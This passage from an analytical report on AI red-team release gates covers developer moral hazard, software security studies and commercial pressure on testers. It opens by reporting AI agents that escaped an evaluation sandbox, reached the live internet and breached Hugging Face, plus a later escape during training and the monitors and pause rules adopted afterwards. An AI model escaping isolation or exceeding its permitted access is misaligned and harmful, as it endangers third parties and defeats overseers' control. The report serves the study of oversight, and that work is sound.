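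OpenAI asked METR and Redwood, the outside investigators, to examine only July 7 to 13, Fortune (2026) reports, which left out the missed warnings in May and June. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. METR and Redwood took no payment and praised OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 transcripts, but the public account of why nobody stopped the agents earlier comes mainly from OpenAI. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

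Preventing this kind of harm requires reliable isolation, monitoring during the test, and someone with the authority to stop it. OpenAI already used monitors to read models' chain of thought during many training runs, but not during these evaluations. It has since extended the monitors to all evaluations of its most capable models and added safety reviews between stages of model development.

OpenAI then replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene.

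As Diario TI (2026) points out, this was the company's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it. During its investigation, OpenAI had also used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved, so the replay shows less about how the system would handle something new. And an early alert helps only if people act on it, which they did not do in June. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

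A real escape in September provides better evidence, because nobody had prepared the monitors for it. During a training run, a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This response was far quicker than the one in July, but the model had already reached the internet. OpenAI paused its frontier training for 11 days to strengthen the safeguards around its agents.

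## Why might a release gate make developers less careful?

Developers may build a product differently when they know it will be tested. If the team behind the email assistant expects the red team to find every serious fault, it may spend less time preventing faults, leaving more for the testers to catch. Some of the most useful research on this problem is about nuclear guards and factory inspections.

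### More guards and less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. Extra guards are a form of redundancy, which in engineering means adding spare components in case one fails. Sagan argued that redundancy can backfire through common-mode failure, social shirking and overcompensation.

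In a common-mode failure, one event disables all the components at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of a jet with several engines. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures would do this. Suppose that each engine also has a 10% chance of failing, which is far worse than any real engine. The chance of a crash is then 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, and 11.5% with three. A recruit who secretly works for the attackers is the equivalent, among guards, of the engine that catches fire.

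A release gate also creates dangers, because someone could steal the unprotected models that testers receive, and the test itself can cause harm, as it did at Hugging Face.

Social shirking means doing less because other people will make up for it. Guards can do this because, unlike spare engines, they know about each other, and Sagan complained that the technical literature on reliability rarely considers this. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the mistake got through partly because there were so many reviewers, but this is a guess, and ten reviewers might have missed it too.

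Overcompensation means taking more risks because a system seems safer. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. A critical joint in its booster rocket had two O-rings, and the second was supposed to seal the joint if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company responsible for the booster, warned that cold weather might affect the first ring. Four senior Thiokol managers supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, which the cold then disabled along with the first.

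Others explain the decision differently. A presidential commission emphasised pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed NASA's rules and culture for making risky operations seem normal. But Sagan's explanation fits the recollection of one Thiokol manager, who said that if the engineers were right about the first ring, the second would still seal. A software team could make a similar mistake by giving the email assistant access to users' bank accounts because it expects the red team to check it.

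### How strong are these effects?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance. But he replied that Sagan had shown only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. Bunn argued that some effects favour a larger force. Guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected the attackers to outgun them. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. A larger force can also have two people present for every critical task, which limits what a single traitor can do.

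Bunn then showed that Sagan's result depends heavily on how much each added guard makes the others shirk. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards act independently, the force does best with two guards, at 84%, and is useless with six. Bunn assumed instead that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. If the reduction is only 5%, the force soon becomes almost 100% effective as guards are added and stays there well beyond 15 guards.

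Nobody had published data that could show which curve was right. Bunn suggested collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a plant. Those data would probably understate shirking, because the guards know that an exercise is under way.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) examined Sagan's three effects in a computer simulation, which supported two of them. An earlier conference version includes the equations. The simulated country starts with eight guards but needs ten, and its administrators hire more whenever security seems too low. Without any of Sagan's effects, they reach their target.

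The simulation represents common-mode failure by letting in more infiltrators as the force outgrows its managers' ability to supervise it. Security improves at first, then falls before reaching the target. The administrators respond by hiring again, which lets in still more infiltrators.

Shirking and overcompensation reduced security only indirectly. Because guards shirked, the country needed 17 or 18 of them to do the work of ten, by the paper's figures, and the extra hiring made infiltration worse. Overcompensation led administrators to open more risky facilities, until even a weak adversary became a serious threat.

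The result for shirking depends heavily on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, however many colleagues the guard has, so enough hiring can always make up for the shirking. If effectiveness fell to zero, as in Sagan's example, no amount of hiring would help. The simulation used no data on real guards, so it can't settle the disagreement between Sagan and Bunn. It does suggest a practical lesson, because security held up better when managers improved supervision as the force grew.

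### Moral hazard

Sagan's guards all do the same job, whereas developers influence how many faults a product has and testers look for those faults afterwards. The developers' temptation to rely on the testers is a form of moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears or intercepts part of the consequences. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains that it arises when an action is a burden to the person taking it and others can't fully observe it. Care in programming fits this description. A manager can see whether the engineers finished the email assistant on time, but not how long they spent thinking about what a hostile email might do.

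The paper also summarises a 1982 model by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which team members share what they earn. Suppose one member receives a fifth of the earnings but bears the full cost of their own effort. An extra hour of work that costs them $30 and earns the team $100 brings them only $20, so they won't work it, even though the team would gain. Holmström showed that if effort is hidden and the members divide exactly what they earn, no way of dividing it will generally solve this problem. The team may need monitoring, penalties or some other arrangement.

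*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) applies similar reasoning to people who check independently for the same error and all face punishment if it gets through. One person's effort matters only if everyone else misses the error, so each person free rides on the others and does less as the group grows.

Whether the whole group becomes less reliable depends on how much extra effort it takes to miss fewer errors. Suppose a lone checker would miss 1 error in 100, and that halving the miss rate always takes the same amount of extra effort. With two checkers, each would miss 1 error in 10, and together they would still miss 1 in 100, so the second checker would add nothing. By Cheng's condition, extra checkers improve reliability if each further halving takes more effort than the last, and reduce it if each takes less.

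In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian considers two people who work one after the other, when reliability depends on their total effort. The first can do nothing and leave the work to the second. The result is never more reliable than if both had acted at the same time, and it can be less reliable. Varian recommends that the person with less to gain from reliability, relative to the cost of their effort, go first, so that the other has good reason to do the work properly.

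With a release gate, developers do their work before the testers do. If developers have more to gain from a sound product than testers do, they may leave the work to the testers, who have less reason to do it well. This is a good argument for rewarding testers for finding faults. But Varian treats the two groups' efforts as interchangeable, and a tester who finds a bad design usually can't replace it.

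In laboratory experiments, people don't always put in less effort when someone else inspects the same work. In two experiments reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), volunteers searched simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. First inspectors did not put in less effort than people working alone. When second inspectors could see the first inspector's marks, they spent less time searching than first inspectors did, but not significantly less than people working alone. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

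Cymek also describes an earlier study in which people monitored a simulated chemical plant at the same time as a partner. They shirked so much that two people together did no more checking than one person alone. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found that a backup check could either strengthen or obscure accountability, and that accountability could improve both accuracy and time spent on the task.

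Cymek's first inspectors may have kept up their effort in the second experiment because their partners could see and judge their work. Developers are in a similar position if testers' reports show which team introduced each fault. But developers also have features to finish and a launch date to meet, whereas the inspectors only had to check images.

### A small model of care

The following model, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrates how a gate can reduce care so much that more faults reach users. Baiman, Fischer and Rajan (2000) analysed a related problem, in which a supplier spends money to prevent defects and a buyer spends money to find them, with moral hazard on both sides.

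Suppose a team is building a feature that might have one serious fault. Its care, e, is the probability that it avoids the fault. Care costs c·e²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If the fault is present, the gate finds it with catch rate d, and the team pays a rework cost R for the repair, delay and blame. Otherwise the fault escapes and the team loses L. The team's expected cost is

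c·e²/2 + (1 − e)[(1 − d)L + dR]

The expression in square brackets is what the team expects to pay if the fault is present. To find the cheapest level of care, differentiate the whole expression with respect to e and set the result to zero. This gives

e = [(1 − d)L + dR]/c

up to a maximum of 1. At this level, a little more care would cost as much as it saved. The probability that a fault reaches users is (1 − e)(1 − d).

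A gate therefore has two opposite effects. It catches some faults, but if a caught fault harms the team less than an escaped one, it also gives the team less reason to prevent faults, so the team takes less care. The table measures harm to the team in weeks of its work. In every row an escaped fault does harm equal to ten weeks of work (L = 10), and c is 12.5 except in the last row.

| Case | Care (e) | Weeks spent on care | Chance that a fault escapes |
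|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.80 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Gate catches half (d = 0.5), cheap rework (R = 2) | 0.48 | 1.4 | 26% |
| Gate catches 90% (d = 0.9), cheap rework (R = 2) | 0.22 | 0.3 | 8% |
| Gate catches half, costly rework (R = 8) | 0.72 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Gate catches half, cheap rework, team learns (c = 7.5) | 0.80 | 2.4 | 10% |

Without a gate, the team spends four weeks trying to prevent the fault and succeeds 80% of the time. With a gate that catches half of all faults, the team's average loss from a fault falls from ten weeks to six, so it spends less than a week and a half on prevention, and 52% of features have the fault. The gate catches half of these, so 26% of features reach users with the fault, compared with 20% without the gate.

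The team is still better off, because its total expected loss, including the time spent on care, falls from 6 weeks to about 4.6. A manager who looked only at the team's losses would consider the gate a success.

If the gate catches 90% of faults, the team takes hardly any care and 78% of features have the fault, but only about 8% of all features reach users with it. A gate that catches less than about 69% of faults lets more of them reach users than having no gate would. The worst outcome is at a catch rate of about 34%, where nearly 28% of features reach users with the fault.

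A strong gate makes users' safety depend almost entirely on the test. If the team believes the gate catches 90% of faults but it catches only half, about 39% of features will reach users with a fault, nearly twice as many as with no gate. This is a serious risk for AI products because companies seldom know their red team's catch rate, and a rate measured on last year's faults may not apply to this year's.

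When rework takes eight weeks, a caught fault sets the team back almost as much as an escaped one. The team therefore keeps most of its care, and a gate that catches half of all faults reduces escapes to 14%. At that catch rate, the gate reduces escapes only if rework takes more than five weeks. If rework takes at least 7.5 weeks, even a very weak gate won't increase escapes. Rework stays short when a company lets engineers spend an afternoon blocking the testers' exact wording. Requiring a root-cause fix makes failing the gate a bigger setback and also protects users better.

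The last row covers the case where testers explain what they find, so the team learns to avoid similar faults with less work. The team can then avoid the fault 80% of the time with 2.4 weeks of care instead of four, and the gate catches half of the remaining faults. In this model, the same lessons would be even more valuable without a gate, because a team facing the full ten-week loss would avoid the fault every time. In practice, though, developers may be able to learn these lessons only from the testers' findings.

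The effect of a gate also depends on how careful the team was to begin with, because a careful team has more room to become less careful. If care took twice as much effort (c = 25), the team would let the fault through 60% of the time without a gate. A gate that caught half of all faults would reduce this to 38% if rework took little effort, even though the team would take less care.

These results fit the psychology of group work fairly well. Shepperd (1993) argues in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* that people put in little effort when they see no value in contributing, see no connection between their contribution and a good outcome, or find contributing too burdensome. A gate weakens the connection between care and outcome, since users may be safe even if the team was careless. But the burden of rework gives the team another reason to avoid faults, and learning makes it easier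 to be careful.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes the team's loss from an escaped fault but not the harm to users if their private mail leaks. With the weak gate and quick rework, the team saves 1.44 weeks per feature, while the chance of an escape rises by six percentage points. If each escape does users more than 24 weeks' worth of harm (1.44 divided by 0.06), the gate does more harm than good overall, even before counting the testers' pay.

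Varian's remedy for a similar problem is to fine whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply an amount equal to the harm done to others. In the model, even a fine of five weeks per escape would reduce the weak gate's escapes from 26% to 16%.

Products can also have several kinds of fault. Suppose a feature might be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which the gate catches 90% of the time, and might also encourage emotional dependence over several months, which the gate never catches. If the team takes separate precautions against each, the gate will make it less careful only about jailbreaks. But some precautions, such as a thorough design review, can prevent both faults.

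Suppose the same care prevents both faults equally well and costs twice as much as care against only one (c = 25). Without a gate, each fault reaches users 20% of the time. With the gate and cheap rework, the red team's record on jailbreaks would look excellent because only about 5% of jailbreak weaknesses would reach users, but the other fault would reach them about 49% of the time.

The model fixes the number of features, so the team can't undo the gate's benefit by building more. If a team with the 90% gate released three times as many features in the same time, it would let through an average of 0.23 faults, compared with 0.20 before the gate. *Incentives for Quality through Endogenous Routing* allows for this kind of trade-off by letting workers choose how long to spend on their first attempt at a job, which determines both the quality of their work and how much they produce.

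A pass mark can also affect effort. *Shaming, stringency, and shirking* (2025) found that when inspectors sorted chicken producers into categories for Salmonella, producers worked to reach a better category but made less effort when they missed its threshold. Publishing the categories reduced this problem, although some producers still gave up when the threshold was too strict. The study recommends either publishing a continuous measure or penalising the worst producers. A software team that must pass before release has less freedom to give up, but it may well do no more than the pass mark requires.

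Finally, the team in the model can't influence the gate, but real teams can, and some of that influence is useful. *Vendor Certification and Appraisal* finds that when a buyer's inspections are highly effective, the buyer has to stop suppliers from inspecting the goods first, because the suppliers' inspections cause delay and other costs. A software company, by contrast, would probably be glad if its developers tested their own work before the red team did.

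A gate can also lead developers to weaken it. Norman warns that the most dedicated workers will defeat a security measure that gets in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door. The 14% figure for costly rework is based on the gate still catching half of all faults. But a team that faces eight weeks of rework has a strong reason to steer testers away from weak spots, or to press them to play down what they find. If this reduced the catch rate to 20%, about 19% of features would reach users with the fault, almost as many as with no gate.

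## What have studies of software developers found?

The care model predicts that developers will take less care if a gate catches many of their faults and repairs are easy. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed developers about security, run experiments with them and worked alongside them for months. The results bear on three different claims: that developers leave security to others, that testing fails to change how they work, and that testing makes them less careful. Only the third would support the model's prediction of moral hazard, because developers who never thought about security, or who work as they did before testing, have not become less careful.

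There is good evidence that many developers leave security to others, less evidence that testing doesn't change their routines, and very weak evidence that testing makes them less careful. The studies are about software security in general, not AI, and none compares teams that face a release gate with similar teams that don't.

### Leaving security to others

For *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle*, Assal and Chiasson (2018) interviewed 13 professional developers about 15 teams, each at a different North American company. The researchers rated how consistently each team considered security at six stages of its work, from design to the testing done after development. Six teams considered security at most stages, while the other nine barely considered it or didn't consider it at all.

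In nearly all the teams, developers neglected security when they tested their own code. One developer said that he checked whether his features worked, and that looking for vulnerabilities was "someone else's to do", since the company had a testing team that knew more about it. This division of labour is sensible if the testers do look for vulnerabilities, but developers did not always know whether they did. One assumed that his company's standard tests covered security, because otherwise the company would have had a lot of trouble by now. Another had never seen her company's quality team report a security bug, and her own team ignored security at every stage.

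Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025) went back to the same interviews in *Software security in practice* to find out why developers attend to security or neglect it. The reasons for neglect included "not my responsibility" and "security is handled elsewhere". If a whole team thought this way, even developers who believed in security could lose interest and concentrate on work their employer valued more. Some teams lacked time, money or expertise, and some developers doubted anyone would bother to attack a small company.

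Developers also neglected security when doing so had no consequences for them. One said that people would blame him less for a bad security decision than for a bug that broke a feature. In the care model, a gate could make such a developer more careful, not less, provided that failing it caused him some trouble.

These interviews explain the attitude well but can't show how common it is. The 13 developers were volunteers, and each gave only one person's view of a team. The 2025 paper adds a closer analysis but no new participants, so it does not independently confirm the earlier one.

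Assal and Chiasson (2019), in *Think secure from the beginning*, surveyed developers in Canada and the United States and received 123 valid responses. Most respondents rejected statements that implied ignoring security or putting it off. They were generally satisfied with their teams' security procedures, but thought their software probably had vulnerabilities. Assal and Chiasson blame a lack of organisational support, such as having no plan for security, more than developers' attitudes. The developers may have overstated their concern for security, though, because few people will tell a researcher that they don't care about it.

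A larger survey suggests that a company can do a lot about security while its developers spend little time on it. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, analysed 962 responses from people who code frequently, collected up to January 2022. They asked which of 12 common security practices each workplace used, including hiring outside penetration testers. In workplaces that used all 12, 91% of developers said their team gave security a lot or a great deal of priority, but 59% spent about two hours a week or less on it.

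The developers in those workplaces may have been leaving security to specialists. Or, as Ryan and colleagues point out, security may have been so much a part of their ordinary work that they didn't count it separately. The sample was also not random, since most participants found the survey through well-known programmers who posted it to their online followers.

### Whether anyone asked for security

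Developers may neglect security because nobody has asked for it. Ryan and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which students, freelancers and professional developers wrote code to store passwords, a task that obviously calls for security. When the instructions asked for secure code, the odds of a secure solution were up to 30 times higher. Freelancers who believed they were writing software for real use were more than three times as likely to produce a secure solution if asked to.

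In *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, Rauf, Lopez and colleagues examined how developers respond to insecure code when the questions don't mention security. They recruited 124 freelance developers through two online marketplaces and gave them two pieces of code with known vulnerabilities. Participants had to explain what the code did, whether they noticed anything in particular about it, and how and why they would improve it. Attention to security was uneven, and scores were low in every group.

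The experiment mainly tested whether developers pay more attention to security when they think of themselves as members of a community, a prediction Rauf and colleagues had registered before collecting the data. They found no significant difference between the groups, but their method of getting people to think this way had not worked, since participants in all three groups identified with other developers to much the same degree. The study therefore can't show whether a sense of community affects developers' attention to security.

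A release gate could act as a request for security. If the engineers behind the email assistant know that testers will try to steal private mail, they also know that the company cares about protecting it. But they could equally conclude that protecting it is the testers' job. No participants in these experiments were told that someone would test their code afterwards, so the results don't show which conclusion developers would draw from a gate.

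### A year with one product group

In the closest study of what happens after a test, researchers from the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology in Germany and elsewhere spent a year examining a penetration test and its aftermath at a major software vendor. *First-time security audits as a turning point?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the test made developers more aware of security, but lasting improvements were hard to achieve because nobody had the specific job of representing security. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) reaches the same conclusion and recommends that consultants who run such tests also address how the development team communicates and organises its work.

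*Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) describes what changed after security consultants tested a group's product, reported the vulnerabilities and trained the developers. The developers came to understand security better, and they dealt with the reported vulnerabilities as part of stabilisation, the work of making existing code reliable. But they went on developing new features as before, and security remained "intangible" in that part of their work.

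The same thing could easily happen with the email assistant. Suppose testers report that a hostile email can make it leak private mail, and two engineers fix the problem. The next month, another engineer lets the assistant read calendar invitations. Nobody asks what a hostile invitation could do, because the company fixed the leak without making that question part of how it plans new features. The testers would find much the same fault again.

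Members of the group recognised that they needed to change, yet defended the structure that prevented it. That structure was presumably also how they got features finished, and a developer who stopped to examine every feature for security would have been doing unscheduled work. More training would not have solved that. Poller and colleagues conclude that a security initiative has to manage organisational change as well as provide expertise and tools.

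The 2016 and 2017 papers appear to draw on the same fieldwork, so they probably count as one case. Neither had a comparison group, and the 2017 paper describes testing and training together, so it is hard to tell how much of the new awareness came from the test. The case does show that a company can fix everything its testers report and still build its next feature the old way, but not how often this happens.

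This finding isn't evidence of moral hazard either, because the group developed features as carefully as before. A first penetration test also gives developers little reason to relax, since they can rely on testers only if they expect them back before each release. A standing gate, which tests every release, might affect developers quite differently.

### After someone finds a fault

In other teams, finding a fault did change how developers worked. One team in Assal and Chiasson's interviews had given little thought to security until the company hired a tester who set out to break the product. He found a serious problem, and the developers realised that users might be able to see other people's information. They began checking that any information a user requested belonged to that user's account. Because they applied this check throughout the product, it was close to a root-cause fix. The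 company also added security to its final tests, but the team still did not consider security when designing software.

In Assal and Chiasson's survey, 43 developers had experienced a security problem with their software. Of these, 79% said it had made them more concerned about security in the long term, and 77% saw the same change in other developers on their team. The survey counted several kinds of problem, including shipped vulnerable code (reported by 24% of all participants) and vulnerabilities found before shipping (14%), and some participants reported both. The 79% figure therefore doesn't show whether developers learn as much from a fault caught at a gate as from one that reaches users. Greater concern also may not change how developers work, as the Fraunhofer group found.

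Even a breach does not always change how developers work. In Ryan and colleagues' survey, more than half of the respondents who had experienced a breach in their code reported lasting improvements, about a quarter reported no improvement, and the rest made improvements but abandoned them within a few months. A tester's report about a fault that never harmed anyone will presumably have less effect, particularly if the fault was quick to fix.

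How testers report a fault probably matters too. Some developers in a study by Assal and colleagues learned a good deal from testers who showed them how to reproduce a problem, explained it and suggested fixes. Another developer described testers who knew nothing about the code and simply returned it marked "fail". Both companies tested their products, but only the first kind of report does much to help developers avoid the next fault.

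### A security engineer inside the team

*An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) describes a team whose habits did change. A doctoral student worked as an engineer at a US software company three days a week for eight months. The student took part in planning, coding and reviews, and kept notes on how the team handled security. One of the team's five software engineers had a strong background in security.

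That engineer found problems in colleagues' work and explained them in terms of the product they were all building. During one code review, for example, he noticed that a colleague might be misusing an encryption library. The team investigated and found that the mistake could also have made the program run out of memory. General advice about encryption would have helped them much less. Over the eight months, the engineers applied more of this knowledge in their own work, and some of it became the team's normal practice.

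This team differed from the Fraunhofer group in more than having an inside expert, so comparing the two doesn't show that companies should hire one instead of outside testers. About two months before the student arrived, managers had told the US team to adopt secure development practices, and they supported the security engineer's efforts. He had worked with the team for more than a year and a half, so he was probably there well before the managers intervened. If so, having an expert on the team had not been enough by itself. The team also made security-related products, which may have made its members unusually receptive.

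Even with this support, expertise was not always enough. The security engineer did not know every detail of the product, so some of his proposals didn't fit it. Other engineers sometimes knew how to fix a security problem but left it alone, perhaps because they were short of time or customers would never see the improvement.

At the managers' request, the team also tried a small automatic gate, a tool that checked outside software components for known vulnerabilities. At first the tool was on by default, and engineers could not merge new code into the product if a check failed. The team then switched it off by default and opened a separate ticket for the vulnerabilities it had found. Like the Fraunhofer group, these engineers kept security repairs apart from feature work, even though their managers wanted security to be part of development.

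### Does testing make developers less careful?

In the interviews, the prospect of a test sometimes made developers more careful. One of Assal and Chiasson's participants was on a team that expected its final security test to find nothing. "If they find a security issue, then you will be in trouble," she said. Assal and colleagues list "audit fear" among the reasons developers attend to security. They also quote a developer who challenged herself to submit code that drew no comments from reviewers, though she had never succeeded.

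Fear of a test can also produce the wrong kind of effort. One developer said his team tested for security only when it expected outside auditors, and only so that their penetration test would find nothing. The audit got the team to do more, but the team still ignored security when designing, writing and reviewing its code. If it fixed only what it expected the auditors to look for, users may not have gained much.

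The team with the strictest gate was the most careful of the 15. Its independent testers had to approve the product, and developers could dispute a finding but had to justify dismissing it. It was also the only team that consistently considered security during design, working out likely threats before anyone wrote code.

A count based on Assal and Chiasson's ratings shows the same pattern across the 14 teams for which they had information about final testing. In the table, "consistent" means the team actively considered security at that stage.

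| Security in final testing | Number of teams | Consistent when writing code | Consistent in code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Partial or absent | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the table, teams with thorough final tests also took more care earlier in development, the opposite of what one might expect if final tests made developers careless. But a company that values security will probably both test its products thoroughly and encourage secure coding, so the pattern doesn't show that testing makes developers careful. There could still be a moral-hazard effect if developers at these companies would have been even more careful without the test. With only 14 teams and one informant for each, the table only gives a reason to doubt that the effect is large and universal.

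The studies contain a few hints in the other direction. The developer who left security testing to others considered his team's code-checking tool weak compared with penetration testers, and the team used it mainly to check that code met industry standards. In the US team, an engineer saw little need to check what people typed into a form because only administrators could use it. Both relied to some extent on another safeguard. But the developer may have been right about the tool, and the engineer was relying on access limits rather than a test. Neither study shows what they would have done without the other safeguard.

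To find out whether a gate makes developers less careful, researchers would need to count the faults in a product when it reaches the gate. Counting only the faults that reach users isn't enough, since a gate can reduce that number even while developers become more careless. Suppose a company has ten teams building AI assistants on the same model and introduces a red-team gate for five of them, chosen at random. Researchers could then have the same testers examine new features from all ten teams and compare the number of faults per feature. The five teams without a gate must not expect this examination to affect their releases, or they would in effect have a gate too. But the company would still have to repair any dangerous fault the testers found, and after a few such repairs those five teams might well start to rely on the testers.

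## How does pressure to release change the test?

A company that runs its own release gate also decides how hard the gate is to pass. Each failure delays the launch, gives engineers more work and may let a competitor get ahead. A weaker test avoids these setbacks, and the faults it misses may hurt users more than they hurt the company.

Suppose the red team finds a fault in the email assistant, and a proper repair would delay the launch at a cost of $4 million. Launching without the repair carries a 10% chance of $60 million in damage, of which the company would pay $20 million. The repair therefore saves the company an expected $2 million, less than the delay costs. But it saves the company and its users an expected $6 million in total, so the delay is worthwhile once users' losses are counted.

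Managers under pressure to release a system can weaken its test beforehand, which leaves much less of a record than a chief executive overruling a failed test. They can schedule the test for the last week before release, leave awkward features out of its scope, give the testers five days, or choose testers who hope for another contract. After a failure, engineers can block only the examples in the report, and the company can keep the report private. Because every test needs limits, many of these choices can also have honest reasons, and outsiders often can't tell pressure from ordinary planning.

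### What testers in China described

The most direct evidence of such pressure comes from interviews. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-team work on generative AI or worked closely with it. They included in-house testers and engineers, two outsourced testers, a product manager, an outside expert in risk management and five university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience.

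Testing usually came late. Ren and colleagues count 11 cases in which it began after the software had been built and four just before release, but they don't state the total or whether the two counts overlap. By that stage a company has already paid for the design, and a finding that casts doubt on it could delay the launch. High rework costs can make developers more careful, but they also give managers a reason to hope the testers find nothing.

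One outsourced tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. He described a government project on which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

The other outsourced tester had worked on weather prediction software. When the team got the system to produce false disaster reports, the leaders thought the results might make good publicity on social media. But the team had also found a way into the underlying systems, and the defenders could not close it. The leaders became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

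Both of these testers came from outside firms, so hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee an independent test, probably because a contractor who embarrasses a client may not be hired again. People inside companies felt pressure too. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and makeup said its early results didn't meet Apple's App Store standards. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

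In other cases, a list of words set the scope of the test. Four people at a social media company divided up a list of keywords, discussed only the words assigned to them, and checked whether an AI system used them in its comments on users' posts. The risk expert, who tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. This kind of test has a clear pass mark, but it misses any harm that doesn't involve a listed word, such as an email assistant sending the user's bank statements to a stranger.

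The expert's manager also told testers to use their imaginations and avoid attacks already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those. Nobody can know whether those attacks still work without trying them, because the engineers may have blocked only the published wording.

An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety. She reasoned that violations were common, that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and that the safest product would give customers a worse experience. This strategy makes sense if regulators punish only the worst offender. But if several companies adopt it, each needs to be only slightly better than the worst, and the standard can keep falling.

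In a less bleak account, a team testing an AI therapy product arranged for counsellors to support test users who showed signs of distress, which it considered its duty.

The study shows that these pressures exist, but not how common they are. The sample was small, and some participants recruited others they knew. The study does not include their managers' accounts, and the university researchers were less likely to know how a commercial launch works. The long keyword lists also reflect how Chinese authorities and companies monitor online content, so they may have no close equivalent elsewhere. The incentive to resist findings that arrive late and are expensive to address is more general, but interviews in China can't show how often managers at OpenAI or Google act on it.

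Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, when changes are easier to make and testers seem less disruptive. That would address the timing, but a manager could still choose a convenient list of keywords at every stage.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced its testing time. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises the report, GPT-4 had six months of safety testing, while testers had only days to examine o3, a newer and more capable model. People involved in the testing said it had become less thorough and had too few resources. Sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

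The newspaper also raised concerns about which versions of the models were tested. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions to find out how far someone could misuse them, for example to make a biological weapon. This testing requires custom data and outside experts, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes received a checkpoint, which is a version of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

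OpenAI cited automation to explain the speed of its testing. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The company built automated tests to keep up with these improvements and planned to have experts check that the tests measured the right things.

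The testers' complaints and OpenAI's reply can both be right. Calendar time is a poor measure of effort, because automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took people months. But laboratory studies, specially trained models and an expert's second look at a puzzling result still take time. Suppose some faults can be found only by people, who catch a quarter of the remaining ones each week. Eight weeks of testing would leave 10% of those faults undiscovered, while one week would leave 75%, however many automated tests the company also ran. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of the same month shows the danger, since only human testers had sensed that something was wrong.

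By autumn 2026, OpenAI was more willing to accept delays. But its training pauses and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra followed serious incidents or poor test results, so they don't show how much time testers get before an ordinary release.

Outside testers still had little time, as AISI found with GPT-6 Astra. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood initially had two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, then returned twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

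One remedy is a minimum testing period that managers can't quietly shorten. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) mentions a related step at Anthropic, which introduced a 14-day interval before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. A fixed interval guarantees time for testing but doesn't ensure that anyone will use it to run demanding tests.

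### Relaxing the rules when competitors do

Pressure can also change the safeguards a model needs to pass. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

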